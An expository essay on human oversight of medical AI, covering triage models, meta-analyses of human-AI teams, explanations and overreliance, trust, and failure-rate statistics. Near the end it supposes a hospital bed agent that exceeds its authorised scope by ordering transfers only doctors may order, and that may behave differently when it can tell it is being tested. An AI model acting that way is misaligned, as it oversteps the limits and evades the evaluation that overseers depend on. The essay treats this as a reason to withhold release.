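The triage model is wrong for only 1 per cent of patients, so a doctor who overrides it can easily add more errors than she removes. Even if she caught all ten errors in 1,000 patients, she would increase the total by wrongly overriding the model for more than ten of the other 990. It would help her to concentrate on patients with asthma, because the model places a tenth of them wrongly. An explanation that directs doctors to the right group of patients can therefore reduce errors even if they are no better at judging each one.

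These calculations treat all mistakes as equally harmful. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the overseer without the explanation prevents 18 errors and adds about 48. That is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong override. This could be true in triage, where a patient left on the ward may die and one sent to intensive care unnecessarily takes up a bed, though it is less clear if that is the last bed available.

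An overseer also has to correct an error for it to count as caught. When there are several possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong one and choose another that is just as wrong.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the hospital needs about 95 planted errors in each condition. To detect a fall in wrong overrides from 5 to 2 per cent, it needs about 590 correct outputs in each condition. Twenty doctors per condition, with 35 patients each and errors planted in five, would provide both if all their answers were independent. The answers won't be independent, because a suspicious doctor tends to be suspicious about every patient, so a real test needs more doctors.

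### How people and AI do together on average

Most experiments have found that people with AI do better than people alone, but not as well as they could have done. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

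People working with AI outperformed people working alone, with a fairly large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the ward doctor does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the figures were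 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, when an organisation adopts an AI system because it outperforms its staff, those staff may be bad at correcting it.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in this analysis. Its experiments varied greatly, however, and few of them involved generative AI.

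*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

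This time, gains over people working alone were larger in studies that used explanations, but this doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and people are right 70 per cent of the time. If an explanation persuaded people to accept every output, their accuracy would rise by 20 percentage points without their catching any of the AI's errors. The researchers also describe the comparison as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

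The automated screening and data extraction add some uncertainty. A second AI system re-examined random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. The researchers' own checks were small. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign of unpublished unfavourable results.

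There is less evidence about language models in medicine. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence as "limited and mixed" on whether access to these models improves clinicians' diagnoses in realistic settings.

An organisation that is legally required to have human oversight can't remove the overseer because of these averages. It should still measure how the AI performs alone, because otherwise it can't tell whether its overseers are removing errors or adding them.

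### How explanations can make wrong outputs more convincing

In many early studies, explanations seemed to help because the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so they did better the more they followed it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a fairer test by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other participants also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words.

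On the beer reviews, participants alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. When participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw highlights of the words that supported the recommendation, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. The researchers found no significant benefit from explanations on the other tasks either. For the reviews, they also tested highlights that one of them had chosen by hand, and found no clear improvement.

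For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The invented overseer whose rates fell from 60 and 5 per cent to 40 and 2 showed a similar trade-off, but here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the totals. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped participants when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to be wary of the AI.

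An explanation may also have had little to add to the confidence figure, which already indicated which of the AI's answers were more likely to be wrong. The AI misjudged seven of the 25 beer reviews on which it was less confident, and one of the other 25.

Clinicians face a harder version of this problem when the AI has a systematic fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to report a high likelihood of pneumonia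 in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

The heat maps for the biased models showed the fault, at least to someone who knew how to read them, by highlighting features such as low bone density, which indicates age and has no bearing on pneumonia. But according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy that the clinicians lost to the biased models, and the improvement was not significant.

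A study of 35 neurosurgeons also found little benefit. They read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with both the predictions and maps made by SmoothGrad, a slope-based method. The maps added 0.8 percentage points, which was not significant and might have come from the extra practice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists this study as one of eight, or 15.7 per cent of its total, with a low risk of bias.

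| Task | Accuracy without AI (%) | With AI output (%) | With output and explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73 | 76 | 77 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73 | 62 | 64 |

The AI output for the beer reviews included the AI's confidence. In the respiratory failure study, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, every clinician did the first two of their nine cases without AI. The 73 per cent comes from those two cases, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the later ones. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps is sounder because the researchers randomly chose which clinicians saw them.

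The last row is the most relevant to the triage model. A note reading "minus six for asthma" gives doctors the same kind of clue as colour on a bone, and they could miss it in the same way.

### When checking costs less than redoing the work

Some explanations reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) starts from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right. If an explanation is hard to use, they may as well accept the output or do the task themselves.

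Vasconcelos et al. found that when the task was harder, participants used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong outputs than people who saw only the AI's predictions. Overreliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they paid a bonus for doing the task properly. They conclude that overreliance is, at least in part, "a strategic choice".

Suppose a ward doctor has an hour to review a model's placements of 40 patients, and working out one placement herself takes ten minutes. She can redo six and has to trust the model on the other 34. If she can instead check the model's points against a patient's record in one minute, she has time to check all 40. The faster check is useful only if it would expose a mistake. With the triage formula, she can see that the record lists asthma and that the model subtracted six points for it, and judge whether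 that makes sense.

Highlighted words in a beer review save much less work. Participants took about 17 seconds per review and had to read to the end to be sure it didn't turn negative. Bansal and colleagues noticed that someone might stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a bad ending, in which case the highlight saves time only because the reader hasn't checked the whole review. A heat map has a similar weakness, since a clinician still has to read the X-ray to tell whether a patient has pneumonia.

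Effort probably explains only some of the disagreement between studies. An explanation looks more useful when the comparison group sees no AI at all than when it already sees well-calibrated confidence scores. Participants matter too, since online workers in the 2026 meta-analysis gained less from AI than other people did. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite earlier work on automation in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, and holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it. A hospital might therefore benefit more from giving doctors another five minutes than from giving them a better chart.

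### Asking for a judgement first

Another possible remedy is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Some of the best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple additive model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula.

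In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with only two inputs were best at predicting the model's output, so by that measure they understood it. But the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made it greatly overprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The researchers suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Participants had also guessed the model's prediction shortly beforehand, and may have stayed close to that figure.

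In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Those who saw the model's formula were no longer at a disadvantage. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to judge first or later within the same experiment, so other differences between the experiments might explain the result.

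This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model, using

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A doctor who puts the example patient's risk at 50 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 34 and settles on 42 has moved 8 of the 16 points towards the model, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the doctor relied on the model, not whether doing so was right. In the hospital's test, a good overseer would have a high weight for correct outputs and a low one for planted errors.

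First judgements may not stay independent of the model for long. In a pilot study, participants priced each apartment, saw the model's prediction and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-input formula soon gave first estimates closer to the predictions they were about to see, apparently because they had learned the formula. After a year with the triage model, a doctor might similarly take a few points off for asthma without looking at the screen. The hospital could test for this by comparing her first judgements with those of doctors who have never used the model.

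In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved their estimates further below the model's inflated prices, and among people who saw it, those with the formula no longer did significantly worse than those without it. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for judging first. But they wrote it for cases they already knew were odd. A hospital would need software that recognises odd cases by itself, and the model may be right about combinations that are rare in the records.

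Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. That would suit a doctor who wants to follow up a suspicion, but anyone who didn't ask would not have seen the six points for asthma.

Bansal and colleagues adjusted the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the screen also highlighted the words that favoured the other answer. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. Their final answers did not become significantly more accurate, however; to benefit from doubting the AI, people also have to be able to find the right answer themselves.

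Organisations can also divide the work between people and AI. In the 2026 meta-analysis, this was associated with better results, whether measured against people alone or against the better of people and AI working alone, though the comparison was again exploratory. Withdrawing the triage model only for patients with asthma would divide the work in this way.

Asking for a judgement first means the doctor has to do the whole task before the AI can save her any time, which is impossible with 40 patients an hour. The hospital could require a judgement first only for a random sample of patients, or for those near the threshold, and test this as a fifth condition.

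### Errors in a system already in use

Experiments with invented patients can't show how people behave when a mistake would hurt someone, and planting errors in real care would be unethical. Researchers can occasionally study a fault in a working system instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

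A technical fault had caused the tool to calculate some of its inputs incorrectly, often as zero. The researchers could later work out what the score should have been and compare it with the one on the screen. The data covered 11,802 calls before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers used the tool, since their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after its introduction, but they didn't follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

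Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly placed a call in the group that needed a supervisor's approval, they declined to investigate 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the group as a whole. Not all of the decisions in that 34 per cent were mistakes, because workers were supposed to consider more than the score.

These workers may have done better than the clinicians with the biased models because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, they could still look at the original records, which were correct, and had heard the call itself. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanations. The researchers think that showing its inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records. Nobody varied any of these conditions, so the study can't show how much each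 one mattered. Workers hired later, who have never decided without a score, might not do as well.

The triage hospital could copy part of this method. Its software would store every recommendation and final decision. Whenever someone found a wrong input or a faulty term, the safety officer would recalculate the scores and check how often doctors had already noticed the error. For faults that nobody has found, she would need senior doctors to judge a sample of patients without seeing the model's recommendations.

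The sample has to include recommendations that doctors accepted. The overseer who sees only the output catches 60 of 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and wrongly overrides another 45 recommendations. If the hospital reviewed only these 105 overrides, it would learn that slightly more than half were justified, but would find none of the 40 errors among the 895 recommendations she accepted. A random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about nine of those errors.

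## Judging whether the system deserves trust

Counting caught errors tells a hospital how well its doctors work with a model. The hospital still has to decide whether to use the model at all. Explainability and trustworthiness are separate properties, so all four combinations of them are possible:

| | Trustworthy for its use | Not trustworthy for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | The repaired triage formula, if follow-up confirms its predictions | The original triage formula |
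| Opaque | A well-tested network that checks feeding tubes | A neural network trained on the same kind of records as the triage formula |

Anyone can read the original formula, and its scores match the hospital's records, yet it sends ten patients in every 1,000 to the wrong place. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives a more obvious example, a hypothetical rule for allocating donated organs that is simple, transparent and otherwise fair, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood this rule would rightly trust it less.

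The repaired formula, with its asthma term set to zero, belongs in the first cell only provisionally until the hospital has followed enough asthma patients on the ordinary ward.

A feeding tube can end up in a lung instead of the stomach, so staff have to check where it is before they use it. Suppose an opaque network checks the X-rays, and the hospital has tested it on 300 X-rays of misplaced tubes from its own wards. The network flagged all of them. Radiologists had established by other means where each tube was, so the hospital could compare the network's answers with the truth.

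The neural networks in the pneumonia project of the 1990s are a real example of the last cell. They were opaque, and the researchers had good reason to think the networks had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The networks were also the project's most accurate models, so a high score on old records can't show whether an opaque system is trustworthy.

### Trust in a stated contract

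The original triage formula would work well for a health insurer who wanted to predict deaths under the usual care. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build this dependence on use into their definitions. They call any behaviour that people expect of a system a contract, whether or not it is written down. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes that it can and accepts the risk that it won't.

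The triage formula satisfies the contract "this score is the patient's risk under the care that such patients used to get", but for patients with asthma it does not satisfy the contract "this score is the patient's risk on an ordinary ward". A supplier could test the first contract in good faith while doctors relied on the second, which is why Jacovi and colleagues insist on making the contract explicit.

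Trust is called warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Well-funded systems often have both a good model and a polished interface, but a doctor who trusts the model because of the interface would keep trusting it if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is good.

This suggests an experiment in which the hospital measures the doctors' trust, changes how well the model works, and measures their trust again. It could use the original and repaired formulas on invented patients without telling the doctors which was which. If doctors accepted recommendations for patients with asthma equally often from both formulas, their trust would not depend on what the repair had changed. But the experiment would be unfair to a doctor who relies on the safety officer's quarterly figures, because her trust would fall only after the figures showed that the model had got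 worse. Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's opinion as a legitimate basis for trust, so the hospital would need to allow time for the officer's assessment to reach her.

Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. To trust the reasoning, the user must understand how the system really works and find that it matches her own idea of sound reasoning. Someone with no idea of how the task should be done can't gain this kind of trust from even the simplest model. Jacovi and colleagues also write that a model is more trustworthy when its process matches the user's expectations. This seems wrong, because a doctor who believed that people with asthma cope better with pneumonia would be happy to see six points taken off their risk score, but the patients would be no safer.

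Trusting a system's behaviour means trusting the evaluation of that behaviour. The evaluation needs correct labels, test cases that resemble future cases, and a measure that represents the contract. The triage model's calibration test failed on the measure, because it used deaths under past care.

Some researchers don't separate trust from trustworthiness. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". On that definition, the triage model would become more trustworthy if the hospital bought a better screen and staff trusted the model more as a result.

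### Reliability without explanation

If trust can rest on behaviour, a system may not need to be explainable. London argued in 2019 that it often doesn't, at least in medicine. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, he holds that requiring accuracy makes explanation less pressing. Doctors often have only fragmentary knowledge of causes, and he considers it more important to test a treatment's practical merits carefully than to explain how it works.

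Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view with computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. People are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Four things indicate reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
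- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the way someone built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanatory software only moves the problem. A user who sees a heat map or decision tree derived from a black box needs a reason to believe it represents the black box correctly, and the software that made it is opaque too. This is a good argument against trusting a second model without checking it, but it doesn't apply to reading the triage formula itself, or to a claim such as "without asthma she would have gone to intensive care", which anyone can check by running the model.

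The triage formula would do well on the four indicators despite its faulty asthma term. The software adds correctly, and its scores match past deaths. Small errors in the records would hardly change the scores. Its history would also look good if doctors at other hospitals had quietly overruled it for patients with asthma. Only the experts could then catch the fault, and they would need to see the asthma term or notice what was happening to the patients.

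Reliability "overall" is also too coarse a standard for a hospital. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, states that the theory tolerates occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy as long as the algorithm proves reliable overall. The triage model is right for 99 per cent of patients, but never for patients aged 75 or over who have both low blood pressure and asthma. A hospital that accepts reliability in place of explanation should therefore require the model to be reliable for each group of patients.

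Durán and Jongsma argue that a system's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the result and put safety first. Choosing between these approaches takes medical judgement and a discussion of values, however reliable the algorithm is.

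Babic and colleagues try to fill this gap with justifiability. A system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without understanding it. They compare this with a court of appeal, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to find out what actually motivated her. In ISO/IEC's terms, they would accept a justification without the rationale.

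The comparison works better for a single decision than for a system that will make thousands more. Someone could defend each placement of a patient with asthma by pointing out that she was stable and that the ward had a monitored bed, so the fault is visible only in the pattern of placements. Babic and colleagues rightly judge a system by its distribution of harms, and a review of that distribution would show that the wrong placements all fall on older patients with asthma. But the hospital can do that review only after finding out who was harmed.

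### The case for requiring explanations

A test covers the conditions that someone thought to include. Those who want to require explainability can argue that people must understand how a system works to predict what it will do in other conditions.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, shows how this could matter by imagining an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory stands in one postal district, so when a scan is unclear, the algorithm rightly diagnoses a serious cancer in patients who live there. Five years later the factory closes. The algorithm may now overstate the danger, and some patients have operations they didn't need. Nobody can easily tell, because a patient's recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis.

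Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. A readable model would offer another way to find it. Someone who saw that the model added points for the district, and knew that the factory had closed, could remove the points the same day instead of waiting for a trial. But this depends on one person knowing both facts, and a hospital that regularly retrained the model on recent patients might correct the error without anyone understanding it.

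Véliz and colleagues also question the comparison with medicines that doctors used before understanding how they worked. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. An opaque recommendation for chemotherapy may also hide a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which the patient would want to make herself.

Critics also pointed out an apparent contradiction in Durán and Jongsma's original article. Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can justify belief without transparency, but in one passage they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they note that several critics shared worries about the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

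Much of this debate concerns what makes people willing to use a system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides. These include the question of how patients can trust their lives to decisions "whose pathways are unknown and impenetrable", and the reply that clinicians may not need a detailed explanation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. Both could be right about what makes people willing to use a system, but a hospital would still not know whether the system deserved their trust.

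The argument from unforeseen conditions shows that explanations can be useful, but it doesn't show that a system needs them to be trustworthy. It also depends on the explanations being accurate, which is hardest to establish for the opaque systems that need them most. Requiring explanations makes most sense where conditions change often or where nobody can observe the right answer. Neither applies to the feeding-tube network as long as the hospital keeps the same tubes and X-ray machines.

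### How researchers divide

Researchers disagree about whether trustworthiness comes from transparency or from demonstrated robustness. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found this tension when they reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics. They counted how many papers mentioned each of the characteristics in an ISO standard on trustworthiness:

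| Characteristic | Papers (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 21 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Explainability | 12 |
| Robustness | 4 |
| Security | 4 |
| Reliability | 3 |
| Safety | 3 |

The counts don't show that researchers have settled on transparency as the basis for trust. One of the two conferences has "Transparency" in its name, and researchers who study robustness often publish elsewhere. A paper can also mention transparency without claiming that it makes a system trustworthy.

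More worryingly, 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate anything. The other nine most often used surveys, which measure what people think of a system. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for confusing measures of trust, such as questionnaires, with measures of the properties that would warrant it. A hospital that searched this literature for a way to test its triage model would find few methods among the many definitions.

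### Gathering the evidence

The hospital can start by writing down what it expects of the system, the evidence that would support each expectation, and the finding that would make it withdraw approval. It should do this before it sees any results, since people who want to keep a system can usually find a reason to excuse a bad figure. For the repaired triage formula, the list might look like this:

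| Evidence | Expectation | Check | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in conditions of use | The score predicts the risk on the ward | Follow the patients who stay there | 40 or more of the first 200 with asthma die |
| Results by group | No group does much worse than its scores predict | Compare predicted and actual deaths by age, sex and illness | A group shows a gap too large for chance |
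| Security | Only authorised staff can change the formula or the records | A hired tester tries to change both | Someone has changed either, and nobody can say who |
| Monitoring after release | Patients and treatments stay similar to those in the tests | Monthly counts, and notice of new treatments | Asthma care changes, or the counts stop |
| Independent audit | The supplier's results hold up | An auditor repeats the tests on patients the supplier hasn't seen | The auditor can't reproduce them |
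| A party who answers for failures | Someone repairs faults and compensates patients | The contract, and a practice run | The supplier closes or refuses responsibility |

The figure of 40 deaths comes from comparing two possible death rates among 200 patients with asthma on the ward. The repaired formula predicts that 14.9 per cent of them will die, or about 30. If that is right, the chance of 40 or more deaths is only about 3 per cent. If the true risk were 25 per cent, the chance would be about 96 per cent. Because 200 such patients take a long time to arrive, senior doctors should also review each death among them as it happens.

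The audit matters because suppliers have little reason to advertise their products' weaknesses. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a company would lose sales by correcting customers who trust its product too much. Durán and Jongsma think it is impossible to audit an AI system by reading its code, but an auditor can test the system without understanding the model, by choosing the patients, running the system on their cases and counting its mistakes.

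Doctors can take responsibility for a system without understanding how it works, as they do for an MRI scanner. But it isn't reasonable to hold them responsible for faults that the supplier knew about and didn't disclose, so the contract also has to name someone accountable at the supplier.

Approval also has to apply to a particular version. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that a changing system remains the same system only if it performs the same function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. Suppose the supplier retrains the triage formula on the old records and the six points for asthma come back. The product keeps its name and its place on the screen, but by Ferrario's standard it is a different system, which the hospital has never approved. The hospital can't know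 this without repeating its tests, so it should suspend approval after every retraining until the tests have been repeated.

### What 300 tests without a failure prove

The feeding-tube network flagged all 300 misplaced tubes. That doesn't mean it never misses one. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

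p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests, p is 0.0099, so the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the network misses fewer than about 1 per cent of misplaced tubes. A network that missed exactly 1 per cent would pass all 300 tests only 4.9 per cent of the time.

Getting the bound below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single miss in 300 tests would raise it to about 1.6 per cent, and the hospital would then need 473 tests in total, with no further misses, to get it back under 1 per cent.

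The formula also holds only for tests that represent the conditions of use. If the hospital buys a new kind of tube that shows up more faintly on X-rays, the 300 old images provide almost no evidence of how the network will perform on it. Three hundred images of the same 20 patients are not 300 independent tests. And if the developer corrects the network after each miss and reruns it on the same images until it passes, the formula no longer applies, because the developer has fitted the network to the test.

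Each patient group needs its own bound on the failure rate. Suppose the hospital tests the original triage model on 300 typical patients, and experts correctly judge whether each placement is right. The model is wrong for 1 per cent of patients, so there is a 4.9 per cent chance that the test finds no errors. Only about 30 of the 300 patients would have asthma. Thirty tests without a failure would put the bound for that group at 9.5 per cent, and the model's actual failure rate there is 10 per cent. To get the bound for patients with asthma below 1 per cent, the hospital would need to test about 300 of them, which would take about 3,000 typical admissions.

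More tests wouldn't help if the hospital counted a placement as correct whenever the triage model's score matched the old death rates, because the model could pass any number of such tests.

### Judging by behaviour

Failing a test can settle whether a system deserves trust, even when passing it would not. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that manages hospital beds overnight. In internal tests, the agent sometimes exceeds its authorised scope by ordering transfers that only a doctor may order.

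Staying within scope is a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and the tests show that nobody can rely on the agent to keep it. This justifies holding the agent back, even if nobody can explain the failures. An explanation becomes more useful afterwards, when the developer must check whether a repair has removed the cause of the failures or only stopped them in the tests that revealed them.

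Passing the same tests would have justified a much weaker conclusion. An agent in use meets situations its testers didn't foresee, and it may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Internal tests also can't replace an independent audit, because a developer with a product to sell has an interest in believing a good result.

### What explanations add to the tests

Explanations help most where nobody can observe the outcome that matters. No test on the triage hospital's records could have revealed the danger to patients with asthma, but the six points in the formula gave the hospital a reason to investigate before anyone died.

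Explanations can also help testers decide what to test. A model with 46 inputs, as many as the pneumonia data had, has 1,035 pairs that might interact badly. If a safety officer tested every pair at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she would get about 50 false alarms even from a model with no faults. An explanation that pointed to asthma and age would give her one pair to test properly.

Inspecting a readable model can cover cases that no test has reached. The triage formula sorts patients into eight groups, and a doctor can work through all of them in a few minutes, including the group that accounts for only about three patients in a typical sample of 300.

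Yet inspection has limits here too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes inference opacity, where experts can't tell why a model gives a particular output, from training opacity, where they can't tell how the data produced the model's parameters. The triage formula has no inference opacity, but inspecting it doesn't show how the data produced the minus six for asthma.

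The article defends explanations that only approximate a black box. According to its summary in the Hastings Center Report, they can improve users' working understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments on overseers give mixed support for the gain in accuracy. Any real gain benefits the people who use the system, but an approximation that is wrong about patients with asthma is poor evidence that the system treats them safely.

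Explanations add no evidence on several rows of the hospital's list. They don't show whether an outsider can alter the records, whether patients do better with the model than without it, or who will pay if it fails. They also can't settle whether a use is acceptable. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that predicts when individual patients will die. Explaining the prediction to a patient would not address her distress at learning it or whether she wanted to know.

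An explanation of the feeding-tube network's output might look more useful than it is. A heat map centred on the tip of the tube would reassure a radiologist, but it would not lower the 1 per cent bound. If the network was relying on a label that technicians put on difficult cases, the experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that the map might not show it. To check a suspicion like this, she could cover the label on the 300 images and run the network again.
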